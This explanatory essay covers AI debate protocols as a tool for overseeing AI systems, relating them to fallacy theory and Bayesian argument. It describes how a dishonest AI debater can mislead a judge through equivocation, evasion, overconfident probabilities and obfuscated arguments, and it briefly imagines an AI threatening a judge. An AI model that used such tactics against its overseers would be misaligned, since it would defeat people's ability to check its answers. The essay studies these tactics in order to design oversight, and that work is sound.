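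They use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. In a simplified version of their example, Dan claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He argues that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10, but these add up to five only because he counts the number 5 in both ranges.

Ruth can see the trick, but she must choose which claim to dispute. If she disputes the lower half, Dan lists 2, 3 and 5. If she disputes the upper half, he lists 5 and 7. If she says that he has counted a number twice, he replies that the halves do not overlap, so the counts can be added. Each reply is plausible on its own, and a judge who concentrates on the final round is likely to consider only one of them. Ruth could explain all this to the judge in an example this small, but not within 250 characters if the ambiguous term were an unfamiliar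 concept in physics.

The remedy is cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no access to the debate after that point, and quote its answers to the judge. This happens outside the main debate, so it takes up little of the judge's time. For example, Ruth can ask Dan's saved copy which half the number 5 belongs to.

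| The copy's answer | Three primes between 0 and 5? | Two primes between 5 and 10? | What Ruth should attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | True (2, 3, 5) | True (5, 7) | The addition, which counts 5 twice |
| Only the lower half | True (2, 3, 5) | False (only 7) | The claim about the upper half |
| Only the upper half | False (only 2, 3) | True (5, 7) | The claim about the lower half |

Part of Dan's argument fails whichever answer the copy gives. The best answer for Dan depends on which part Ruth will attack, and the copy has no information about that. If it always gives the same answer, it has fixed the meaning of Dan's statement, and Ruth knows where to attack. If its answers vary, some will contradict whatever Dan is now saying.

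The rules let a debater ask the same question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. Suppose Dan is now defending his claim about the upper half, and each copy Ruth questions is equally likely to put 5 in either half. The probability that at least one of ten answers contradicts him by putting 5 in the lower half is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or more than 99.9%. Repeated questioning could also hurt an honest debater. If an honest copy garbled its meaning once in every hundred answers, the probability of getting a damaging quotation in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%.

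The team introduced this rule because of an ambiguity in a real debate. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this does not make the tub overflow, because the ice is taking up room that the air used to occupy. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement does not increase. A copy that answers "only the ice" exposes the flaw in the step from greater displacement to overflow, and one that answers "the ice and the air" exposes the flaw in the claim about sinking, since the air escapes instead of sinking.

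A copy could also refuse to answer, or object that neither option is quite right. Barnes and colleagues hoped the honest debater could rephrase the question until the evasion became obvious. They also reasoned that a debater who would not commit to a claim could hardly use it later to support an argument. But they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

The team also suspected, on theoretical grounds, that the game had no stable pair of strategies, which could make training erratic. Dan wants all his copies to give the same answer, so that they do not contradict each other, but he also wants Ruth to be unable to predict that answer, so that she attacks the wrong claim. If both debaters are copies of one model, whatever allows Dan's copies to agree also allows Ruth to predict their answer.

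A more immediate problem with cross-examination was that nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and colleagues used substitutes. One was to replay the debate from an earlier point whenever a debater gave an unexpected answer, which depended on good faith. Another was to give each debater a partner who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. In an untested version of this, one debater, Ruth, could challenge an answer that she thought her opponent, Dan, had tailored to the situation. Dan's partner would answer the same question, and Ruth's partner would try to guess which answer came from whom. A correct guess would win Ruth's team the debate. A commenter on the write-up pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should issue a challenge, whether or not it suspects anything.

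### A saved copy and a commitment store

A commitment store and a saved copy both hold a debater to what they said earlier, but the store keeps only the sentence. If Dan said "There are two primes between 5 and 10", anyone who wants to use the stored sentence against him must first establish what he meant. With a saved copy, they can ask the copy to explain it. Cross-examination in effect defines a statement's meaning as whatever the debater would have said it meant immediately after making it.

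Ruth can also question Dan's copy about things he never stated, such as his assumption that the water in the glass was fresh. Barnes told Filan that she first thought of making debaters write down, in advance, every claim they might later need. She dropped the idea because an opponent can ask about too many things for anyone to complete the list. A saved copy makes the list unnecessary, because the opponent can question the copy instead.

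One advantage of the store is that players can retract statements. If Ruth realizes in the fourth round that she worded something badly in the first, she can retract the statement and replace it, and the record will show that she did. But her saved copy will keep giving the old explanation. The judge would have to decide whether the difference was a correction or a deception, and the instruction to treat any exposed lie as fatal leaves little room for corrections.

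Cross-examination also does not help against a mistake that the debater makes consistently. If Dan had generalised from three glasses packed with ice, his copy would have explained exactly what he meant, but the generalisation would still have been hasty.

### Asking the same question again

When both debaters want to choose the subject of the next round and one is picked at random, a dishonest debater can ask the same question every time they are picked, so that the debate never reaches a claim the judge can decide. Barnes told Filan that the team was as worried about a forced draw as about a dishonest win, because a debate method that usually ended in a draw would be useless.

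Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, both debaters say at the end of each round whether they are willing to give up a small part of their score to choose the next subject. If neither is willing, the debate ends. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, a random draw decides who chooses.

Suppose that a win scores 1 more than a draw, that each choice lowers a debater's score by 0.1, and that Ruth needs four choices to reach a claim that is obviously false. She loses 0.4 but still finishes 0.6 better off than if she had settled for a draw. If Dan uses four choices to return to the same question, he loses 0.4 and gains nothing. The penalty also limits how long an argument an honest debater has reason to pursue. Ruth has no reason to pursue a flaw that takes ten choices to reach, because the penalties would cancel the gain from winning. A designer would have to set the penalty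 low enough that debaters still benefit from pursuing the longest argument worth having.

The payment also solves a problem that Barnes illustrated with two physicists who each claim that the other has made a mistake. A listener who knows no physics can only guess which accusation to follow up. The physicists know which mistake is real, and the one who is right can afford to pay because the money will come back. By the same reasoning, begging the question should not benefit a debater. If Dan supports his thesis with a reworded version of it, and then supports the reworded version with the thesis, he can keep buying new rounds without ever reaching independent support.

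Dialogue games, including Prakken's, often forbid repetition, and the technical rules of pragma-dialectics forbid a party to repeat a speech act in the same role. Software can enforce such a ban only if it recognises the repetition, which a debater can disguise by rephrasing. Hintikka's proposal to charge for bad moves is closer to the OpenAI rule, but someone must still decide which moves are bad. Under branch payments, every debater is charged the same amount, and one with a sound objection recovers it.

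### Claiming to be too sure

On many questions, the honest answer is a probability. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 98% likely. Ruth says 98%, and Dan says 99.99%. If the claim turns out to be true, the judge prefers Dan's answer because it was closer. That will happen in 98% of cases, so a debater trained only to win will learn to exaggerate.

Barnes and Christiano replaced the simple win with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best average score for reporting the probability they believe. The logarithmic rule gives a debater the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

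| Stated probability | Score if the claim is true (98% of cases) | Score if it is false (2% of cases) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: 98% | ln 0.98 = −0.020 | ln 0.02 = −3.912 | −0.098 |
| Dan: 99.99% | ln 0.9999 = −0.0001 | ln 0.0001 = −9.210 | −0.184 |

Dan scores 0.02 higher than Ruth in 98 cases out of 100, but about 5.3 lower in the other two, which more than cancels his gains. For any probability *p* that a claim is true, a debater who states *q* gets an average score of *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* = *p*. If each debater's reward is their own score minus the opponent's, the rewards still add up to zero, and Ruth's average reward in this example is 0.086.

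Applying the scoring rule requires a decision on whether the claim was true, and in AI debate the judge usually makes it. If judges wrongly reject one true claim in a hundred, a debater who is virtually certain of a claim gets the best score by stating 99%. The rule therefore rewards accurate forecasts of the verdict, which is as good as rewarding honesty only when the verdicts are reliable.

Separate probabilities can also mislead when claims depend on each other. Suppose Dan argues that Ruth's answer is wrong if A and B are both true. Ruth is sure that one of them is false but does not know which. If she gives each a probability of 50%, a judge who treats them as independent will conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore had both debaters assume, when answering a question, that whoever wrote it had answered their own earlier questions correctly.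 If Dan asks whether A is true, answers yes, and then asks about B, Ruth can give A a probability of 50% and B a probability of zero, because she answers the second question as if A were true.

### How much fallacy theory had foreseen

The table gives the nearest equivalent in the theory for each of the five failures.

| Failure | Rule it breaks | What the theory offers | What the OpenAI team did |
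|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging a question | Obligation to defend | An unanswered challenge counts against the player | Structured rounds |
| True claims with a false upshot | Validity or argument scheme | The critic may doubt the link between reason and conclusion | Meta-debate question |
| Shifting a word's meaning | Language use | The critic may raise the ambiguity | Cross-examination |
| Repeating a question | The ban on repetition in the technical rules | Blocking the repeated move | Branch payments |
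| Exaggerating a probability | No close match | Very little | Proper scoring rule |

Argumentation theory already had names for the first two failures and something close to remedies, which might have saved the team some time. A designer who had read Prakken would have known to penalize unanswered challenges, and one who had read the pragma-dialecticians would have let debaters attack the link between a reason and a conclusion from the start.

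Equivocation, in which a term shifts meaning during an argument, is one of the oldest fallacies on record. *Ambiguity in argument* (2010) argues that norms for persuasion dialogues should not ban all troublesome ambiguities, partly because nobody can always tell beforehand which expressions will cause trouble. It proposes that participants be able to criticise an ambiguity and correct their own, with something to discourage nitpicking. Barnes and colleagues similarly concluded from experience that a judge cannot simply rule against whoever is ambiguous, because the honest debater will be ambiguous too. *The dialectic of ambiguity* provides a model in which parties raise an ambiguity as a point of order and then argue about whether the complaint is correct.

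But Ruth could already complain about ambiguity under the earlier OpenAI rules, and this did not work reliably. Her complaint took up space she did not have, and Dan could choose his clarification after seeing what she was attacking. Taking away his knowledge of the context defeated him. Theorists of human conversation had little reason to propose this, since it requires copying the speaker. Labeling the problem "equivocation" would have identified what the team could already see was wrong, without suggesting how to fix it.

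The theory hardly addresses exaggerated probabilities, and the remedy for them came from statistics. Van Eemeren and Garssen's rules do cover presenting a premise as self-evident when it is not, and a claim of 99.99% is perhaps a mild form of that. But a commitment store records whether a player has asserted something, not how confidently, and a rule against overstatement would not help the judge work out how much worse 99.99% is than 99%.

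A list of fallacies also doesn't show how one rule affects another. Structured rounds were meant to stop evasion, but short statements and narrow disputes made ambiguity easier to exploit and true but misleading claims harder to spot. Theorists know about such interactions, as shown by Prakken's example of a consistency rule and a relevance rule that together defeat the better argument. However, the team discovered these particular interactions by playing the debate game.

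None of the five remedies requires anyone to rule that a fallacy has occurred. The judge never has to decide whether B was confused or evasive, or whether Dan's second question is his first in other words. The case for using fallacy theory in AI debate assumed that somebody can recognise violations and act on them, but these rules suggest that good design can often reduce the need to do so. The judge must still decide the last small dispute correctly, but that dispute is about the subject of the debate, such as ice or prime numbers, rather than the debaters' conduct.

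Some bad moves do seem to need a judge who recognises them. The team asked judges which answer was better, to avoid endless arguments about whether statements such as "The king of France is bald" are true or false. Barnes told Filan that this invites arguments about the consequences of the verdict. In American policy debate, a form of competitive debating for students, teams sometimes argue that the judge has a moral duty to vote for them. An AI debater might go further and threaten the judge with horrible suffering unless they choose its answer. This is an appeal to force, which fallacy theorists reject because a threat is no evidence that an answer is correct. The OpenAI rules relied on judges following their instructions, and Barnes said the team had not thought much about what would happen if a debater persuaded a judge not to.

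## Wrong arguments that break no rule

The OpenAI team found ways to stop a debater from dodging questions or shifting the meaning of a word, but found no way to stop one who did neither and still defended a false conclusion. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know for some other reason that the conclusion is false, but neither can find a faulty step in the long argument for it. Only a few steps are wrong and nobody has time to check them all, so the honest debater can say only that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

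Suppose Dan defends a wrong answer with an argument of 1,000 steps. His conclusion depends on every step, and exactly one of them is false. If Ruth and the judge have time to check ten steps, chosen at random, they have a 1% chance of finding the false one. They would have to check 500 to have an even chance.

### Why the rules of dialogue do not help

Ruth can object to very little in Dan's conduct. He offers a reason whenever she asks for one, never contradicts himself and uses every word in the same sense throughout. If the false step is a mistaken premise, it breaks none of the ten rules of pragma-dialectics unless he passes it off as common ground. If it is an invalid inference, it breaks the rule on validity, but Ruth can't say which inference is invalid. Under Krabbe's rules, a charge that "there is a mistake in here somewhere" would fail for lack of proof, and Ruth would have to pay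 the costs.

Ruth could even break a rule herself by continuing to doubt Dan's conclusion, because pragma-dialectics requires a party to give up its doubts after a conclusive defence, and Dan has met every challenge she has managed to make. Cross-examination doesn't help her either. Dan knows his conclusion is false but doesn't know where the mistake is, so he can sincerely say of each step that it is almost certainly right, and a saved copy of him would say the same.

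Walton's definition fits the case better, because Dan's argument is bad, looks good and gets in the way of a correct verdict. But to apply the definition, a judge would first have to know that the argument was bad, which the debate was supposed to establish.

### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that such a number is not prime without revealing its factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them.

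Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 can be factored into smaller primes. Ruth says that it can. She reports that a standard test classifies the number as composite, and she gives a proof that the test is reliable. Dan says that it can't. He picks some number X and claims that no prime factor lies below X and that none lies above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if Ruth could reliably tell which, she could use the same skill to find a factor. She can only say that one of his claims must be wrong because her own argument is good, and Dan can likewise say that some step in her proof must be wrong because his argument is good.

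Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat a real debate. Ruth could explain that factors are notoriously hard to find, so failing to find one is weak evidence, while a mistake in her proof would be much easier to spot. They worried more about their physics questions. As far as they could tell, a debater could defend the wrong answer to each of them with an obfuscated argument that a judge could not distinguish from an honest one.

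*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a rule that would let Ruth challenge Dan for making claims he is in no position to know. Ruth could multiply two large primes of her own and ask a fresh copy of Dan, which has not seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in a certain range. She knows the answer because she chose the primes. If the copy gets it wrong or admits that it doesn't know, she has evidence that Dan can't know whether his claims about RSA-2048 are true either.

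A ban on asserting what one can't know would be a recognisable conversational norm, and it would catch Dan here. But it works only if Ruth can produce problems that look just like the real ones and whose answers she knows. The post's counterexample is a type of cryptographic puzzle for which it is hard to produce even one example together with its solution. A commenter added that the fresh copy could answer "I don't know", and the reply conceded that nobody yet knew a general way to specify which problems are similar enough for that answer to count against Dan.

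### Why an honest argument can look the same

Obfuscated arguments have no distinctive feature that the judge could learn to distrust, since a correct argument can also be long and depend on every step.

| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument that needs every step |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | False | True |
| What its defender says | Each step is very probably right | Each step is very probably right |
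| What the opponent says | There is a mistake, but I can't tell where | There is a mistake, but I can't tell where |
| What a check of one step finds | The step is almost always right | The step is always right |

They differ only in the last row, and a judge who checks a handful of steps will usually miss that difference. Enough checks would reveal it, but if the judge can make that many, both debaters might as well write out their whole arguments for someone to check.

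An argument's length does little to show whether it is honest, because honest arguments can also be long. When the team wrote out parts of some honest arguments about its physics questions, they reached about 30 claims before the arguments were half complete. On the simplest claims, the widest gap between the two debaters' estimates was roughly 100% versus 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

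Dan's argument also has nothing to do with how anyone would reach his conclusion, but this is an unreliable clue because the same is often true of honest experts' arguments. A physicist may know the answer through an instinct for which approach will work, built up over hundreds of problems. To convince a lay judge, she has to replace that instinct with a chain of small steps she has never needed before, and she may not be able to find a mistake in it quickly. If Dan's argument seems suspicious to her, she has the same difficulty explaining why.

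Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to overturn it. Later protocols turn the second condition into a rule.

### Putting a probability on every step

A programmer who reviews a long, tangled function can be fairly sure that it contains bugs without being able to point to any. In the debates described so far, that programmer would lose. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol in which such a reviewer can win. One debater, the prover, defends an answer, while the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely claims are to be true.

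1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that it is correct.
2. The prover breaks the answer down into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The prover chooses a subclaim whose probability looks wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. The debate continues in the same way on that subclaim, until it reaches a claim simple enough for the judge to decide.

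The prover earns a small starting reward if the estimator accepts its answer. It then gains by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors and loses by predicting wrongly. An error can appear as a mismatch between the estimates in one round and the next, or between the last estimate and the judge's verdict. The stakes rise in later rounds, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

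Suppose Dan, the prover, supports a false answer with 100 subclaims, one of which is wrong. Ruth, the estimator, doesn't know which. She says that his answer is false, that each subclaim is 99% likely to be true, and that exactly one is false. These estimates are consistent, so Dan can't gain by pointing out a contradiction. He can only pick a subclaim and say that 99% is too low. If the judge then decides whether that subclaim is true, and the reward equals the size of Ruth's error, Dan gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. His average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, even though Ruth hasn't found his mistake.

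The protocol in effect shifts the burden of proof from Ruth to Dan. He now has to show where her doubts are misplaced, even if she hasn't shown where he went wrong.

But a dishonest estimator can do the same to an honest prover. Suppose Ruth is now the prover, and her 100 subclaims are all true and all necessary. Dan, now the estimator, gives the same estimates Ruth gave before. She can pick any subclaim and correctly say that 99% is too low, but she scores only 0.01 for this, even though Dan was as wrong as possible about her answer.

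To prevent this, the protocol requires stable arguments. An argument has stability *ρ* (rho) if the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing when every subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. In Ruth's argument, each subclaim could have a 1% chance of being the single wrong one, and the conclusion would then be certain to change, so *ρ* is 100.

The rewards depend on the largest *ρ* the designer allows. With a limit of 4 and one level of subclaims, the starting reward for a correct answer is 1/4², or 0.0625. By lying, Dan gives Ruth 0.01 instead of 0.0625. If the limit were 100, Dan would no longer gain by lying, but the starting reward would shrink to 1/10,000, which is a very weak training signal.

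The protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. If the only available argument for a true answer is unstable, the honest prover loses. A dishonest prover still can't gain from an unstable argument, because the estimator can always respond as Ruth did.

An early version of the theorem defined stability in terms of how likely each subclaim was given the others, which led to an error in the main proof. The corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the mistake, and then helped design the protocol described next.

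The only attempt so far to train models under the full protocol did not get far enough to test it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with one to eight billion parameters, small by current standards, on questions about long passages of text. The estimator's probabilities did not steadily improve, the prover barely changed its behaviour, and many subclaims had little to do with the claims above them. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. They argue that scale is not the main cause, though they list model size as a limitation. Given that limitation, and because learning failed even without any attempt to deceive, the experiment provides no evidence about obfuscated arguments.

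### A rule against sensitive arguments

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that dispenses with probability estimates. The second debater can win outright by showing that the first debater's argument is too sensitive, meaning that its conclusion depends too heavily on every supporting claim being right. With Dan going first, it works like this:

1. Dan states his answer.
2. He breaks it down into subclaims and says which of them are true. His answer must follow from them by a method that everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote. If it does not, he loses.
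3. Ruth calculates how sensitive his conclusion is. If the result is above an agreed limit, he loses.
4. Otherwise, Ruth picks one subclaim at random, with odds that come from her calculation.
5. Dan breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the process repeats for a fixed number of levels.
6. The judge decides the last subclaim. Dan wins if he was right about it, and Ruth wins if he was wrong.

Their example is a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject are sound and support it. Suppose the claim is false and there are 99 papers, so 50 make a majority.

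If Dan says that 66 papers support the claim, at most 49 of them do, so he is wrong about at least 17. Checking one of his 66 at random then has at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding an error, or slightly more than one in four. If he says that 50 papers support it, he may be wrong about only one of them, and a random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it.

The calculation in step 3 extends this idea to arguments of any shape. Ruth weights the subclaims so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 4. With 50, a single error is enough, so each paper gets a weight of 1 and the total is 50.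 Ruth then picks subclaims with probability proportional to their weights. If Dan's conclusion is false, his errors have a combined weight of at least 1, so her chance of picking one is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. The sensitivity is the same as the *ρ* in prover-estimator debate.

After Ruth picks a subclaim, Dan defends it with a new set of subclaims. To catch him, she has to pick a false one at every level, so her chance of success is the product of her chances at each level. The table shows the result over three levels for an argument with the same shape at every level.

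| Dan's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Chance of hitting an error once | Chance of doing so three times running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasons, any one of which would be enough | 5 | 1 | Certain | Certain |
| 66 of 99 papers | 17 | About 4 | At least 1 in 4 | At least 1 in 64 |
| 50 of 99 papers | 1 | 50 | Perhaps 1 in 50 | Perhaps 1 in 125,000 |
| 1,000 steps, all necessary | 1 | 1,000 | Perhaps 1 in 1,000 | Perhaps 1 in a billion |

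Ruth has a 1 in 64 chance of catching Dan in one run, but she can repeat the whole process. After 191 runs, she is 95% likely to have caught him at least once. With the 50 papers, she would need about 374,000 runs to reach the same likelihood, so she would do better to check each of the 125,000 claims at the bottom of his argument once.

Ruth doesn't have to know which of Dan's claims is false. She also doesn't have to persuade anyone that he has broken a rule, because the judge or a computer program can repeat her calculation. In an ordinary discussion, Dan could try to answer the objection "Your case collapses if even one of these papers is wrong", but in this protocol it identifies a violation and ends the debate. The rule can't be used to identify an obfuscated argument, but it forbids the kind of argument in which a single error can go unnoticed.

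### What the theorems guarantee

Both protocols guarantee that an honest first debater does well if it can find an argument within the limit and knows the right answer to every subclaim in it. They also guarantee that an honest second debater can do well against any false answer without needing vastly more computing power than its opponent.

The guarantee for the second debater is weaker in prover-estimator debate. Ruth has a good reply to any strategy Dan adopts, but she has to study how he plays to find it. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. In practice, the estimator would need several rounds of training for each one the prover gets, so that it can keep up. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Dan could still get away with a wrong answer to a few of them.

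In the protocol of Li and colleagues, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. Ruth can follow the same procedure against every opponent, and her chance of catching a false answer holds for each question separately. This chance is the same even if Dan is far more capable than she is, because she only has to calculate the sensitivity and pick a subclaim at random. Prover-estimator debate, by contrast, assumes the two debaters have similar abilities. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language summary of that protocol, Irving accepted that the guarantee fails if the prover is much stronger than the estimator and can hide the location of a flaw.

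Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of questions a checker must put to the judge. The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole structure of the argument, question the first debater freely and rely on an honest second debater. If the sensitivity is at least *ρ* at each of *d* levels and no two claims at the bottom are the same, the checker must ask the judge at least 0.8 × *ρ^d* questions to be right at least 90% of the time. Over three levels, that is at least 52 questions when the sensitivity is 4 and at least 100,000 when it is 50. No protocol can avoid this requirement if it treats human judgement as a black box that gives answers but can't be inspected.

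Training may not find a winning strategy even when one exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know in advance how the judge decides and have to learn it from the verdicts. The paper finds that in some cases opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, although two cooperating debaters could do so after a limited number of mistakes. It also finds that a few wrong verdicts can lead to several times as many wrong answers. Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the judge always decides the last subclaim correctly.

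### What the rule costs honest debaters

A limit on sensitivity can clearly defeat an honest debater, although the case for using fallacy theory in AI debate assumed that enforcing the rules would not. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support a claim and Ruth accurately reports this, she exceeds a sensitivity limit of 4 and loses, even though she is right about the claim and about every paper.

Short arguments usually stay within a limit on sensitivity. Ruth's explanation of the floating ice cube needs only two premises, so its sensitivity is 2, well within a limit of 4. She could also keep a long argument within the limit by presenting it in small pieces. A chain of 1,024 steps splits into two halves, each half into two quarters, and so on for ten levels, and no level has a sensitivity above 2. But Dan could split an argument with a single false step in the same way, and the chance of catching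 that step would be 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, the same as if he had presented all the steps at once. A designer who wants to keep the number of runs manageable therefore has to limit the number of levels as well.

It is unclear how often honest debaters would lose in practice. They need only one argument that meets the limit, even if every other argument for the same answer is too sensitive. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that such an argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence for the truth. In the dispute about the ice cube, Ruth could add a measurement of the water level and a statement from a physics handbook to her existing argument. If each of the three were enough by itself, her conclusion would fail only if all three were wrong. But the judge would have to know that they were independent, and a handbook that only reports the same measurement would add nothing.

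Barnes praised the mathematics in a comment on the summary, but said that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and that the protocol does not handle the examples she and Christiano had described. She added that the stability condition rules out conjunctive arguments, which need all their parts to be true, and proofs that require every step to be correct. She was commenting on the early definition, which did not let errors grow from one level to the next. The corrected version allows some growth, but a long proof still exceeds any limit that would keep the work of checking small. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

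Mathematics may be the easiest loss to repair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use debate for everything else. This would not help with claims that depend on many parts but have no formal proof. The claim "None of the thousand components in this system has a security flaw" is false if even one does, so the natural argument for it has a sensitivity of 1,000. People would like a supervised AI system to be able to establish claims of this sort.

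### A norm of argument or a limit on checking

Li and colleagues call their restriction "very natural" for claims that rest on human judgement, and say that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgements at each step and would fail if one of them changed. For example, if a conclusion needs 100 steps and the judge is independently right about each with a probability of 99%, the chance that the judge is right about all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) similarly argue in *How to Avoid Debate* that people make mistakes, so a result that changes when a few of their answers change is "not very meaningful". They suggest making results more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

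On this view, researchers have discovered a norm of reasonable argument that fallacy theorists had missed. None of the ten rules of pragma-dialectics limits how many premises a conclusion may depend on, although perhaps one should. In the case of the 50 papers, even Ruth's defeat seems fair, because the judge has little reason to be confident in a conclusion that one misjudged paper would reverse.

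But this reasoning supports a norm slightly different from the protocol's rule. The worry about fuzzy judgements concerns how uncertain the steps are, whereas sensitivity depends only on how they fit together. A thousand steps of careful arithmetic have the same sensitivity as a thousand guesses that fit together in the same way. The designer also sets the limit according to how many runs are practical, so a faster computer would justify a higher limit without making Ruth's argument any more reasonable.

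Chen and colleagues provide another reason for doubt, because their protocols have no second debater. A single AI system proves its answer to a checker, which spot-checks a few of the human judgements involved. Their protocols for general computations need much the same condition, which is that the result doesn't change if a small share of those judgements is wrong. They cite an earlier proof that, without some such condition, a checker may have to verify every judgement. If the condition is needed even without an opponent, it can hardly come from the duties that two arguers owe each other, and comes instead from checking only a few of many judgements.

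The limit on sensitivity is therefore best understood as a restriction adopted to keep debates tractable. In van Laar and Krabbe's terms, it is an institutional norm, like a word limit, that happens to match good sense where the evidence is uncertain. It helps the judge's inquiry, since the judge cannot use an argument that nobody can check. But Ruth commits no fallacy by exceeding it, and her defeat shows only that this debate could not establish her answer.

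Training rewards don't reflect that difference. Suppose Ruth knows the right answer to a question but has only an overly sensitive argument for it. If breaking the limit counts as a loss, she does no worse by defending the wrong answer. If it counts as a draw, a debater with an equally sensitive argument for the wrong answer gets a draw too. Either way, the reward for that question gives her no reason to tell the truth.

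## Whether following the rules leads to true conclusions

The third premise in the case for using fallacy theory is that enforcing the rules makes correct answers win more often. Obfuscated arguments threaten that premise, because a debater can use one to defend a false answer without breaking a rule. Philosophers who hold an epistemic account of fallacy object more broadly. They define a fallacy as an argument that fails to justify belief in its conclusion, regardless of who is arguing, and they see no reason why following the rules of argument should lead people to true beliefs.

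### Two parties who agree on something false

John Biro and Harvey Siegel hold that the central purpose of an argument is to take people from what they already know, or justifiably believe, to something new. Siegel and Biro (2010), in *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma*, argue that two people can follow every rule of pragma-dialectics without achieving this. They may start from the same unjustified belief, or both accept a bad way of reasoning, such as the gambler's fallacy (the idea that a run of losses makes a win more likely).

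In one example, two voters agree that the most handsome candidate should be elected but disagree about who that is. They follow the rules of discussion, one persuades the other, and both vote for the same man. Garssen and van Laar (2010), in *A pragma-dialectical response to objectivist epistemic challenges*, accept that the voters have argued reasonably. They reply that people mostly argue where they have no agreed test of truth, so a theory of argument should not decide in advance which premises are absurd. They add that handsomeness might turn out to be a sign of political strength, and that anyone who doubts this can make it the subject of another discussion.

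That reply is harder to accept when applied to an example in *Rationality, Reasonableness, And Critical Rationalism* (2006), also by Siegel and Biro. A white racist plans to vote for a black candidate who reminds him of his father, and another racist talks him out of it by appealing to the prejudice they share. Further discussion could expose the prejudice only if someone took the other side, and neither of them has a reason to.

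Two copies of one model could easily be in the same position. Suppose the ice cube is floating in sea water, and Ruth and Dan both wrongly believe that salt makes no difference. The level will rise slightly, so this time Dan is defending the correct answer. But he'll never give the reason it's correct, and Ruth will probably win without breaking a rule.

Pragma-dialecticians agree with their critics that following the rules does not guarantee a true conclusion. Garssen (2023), in *A Reaction to Critique from the Epistemological Sidelines*, writes that the model of a critical discussion tests whether a position can withstand the other party's criticism, and is not designed to produce consensus about the truth or a final justification of anyone's position. The two camps disagree about whether a theory of argument should offer more. The third premise can still hold without a guarantee, since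 it requires only that the rules help.

### Strength that depends on the evidence

Some psychologists and computer scientists have given the epistemic account a mathematical form. They treat an argument as evidence and use Bayes' theorem to calculate how far it should change someone's confidence in the conclusion:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

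On this view, a fallacy is an argument that leaves its conclusion improbable. The probability calculation does not depend on whose turn it was to speak or what anyone had conceded.

An argument from ignorance concludes that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or the reverse. A passenger who finds no 9.15 train in a complete timetable can safely conclude that there isn't one. A walker who has never seen an otter in the local river has a much weaker case for concluding that there are none. Both arguments have the same form, but the timetable would almost certainly list the train if it existed, whereas otters are easy to miss. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, conclude that the textbook examples of this fallacy are weak arguments of a legitimate kind. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A bayesian approach to informal argument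 fallacies*, extend the analysis to circular arguments and slippery slopes, which also share their structure with widely accepted arguments. Korb, in *Bayesian Informal Logic and Fallacy*, likewise finds more merit in the traditional fallacies than most writers allow.

If the Bayesian account is right, a rule that bans a form of argument will ban good arguments along with bad ones. The account also makes some disputes about conduct unnecessary. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, include the reliability of a source in the strength of an argument. If Dan mentions that Ruth has misquoted the physics handbook before, a judge who follows this approach only has to estimate how much more likely that record makes another misquotation, and doesn't have to decide whether Dan was allowed to mention it.

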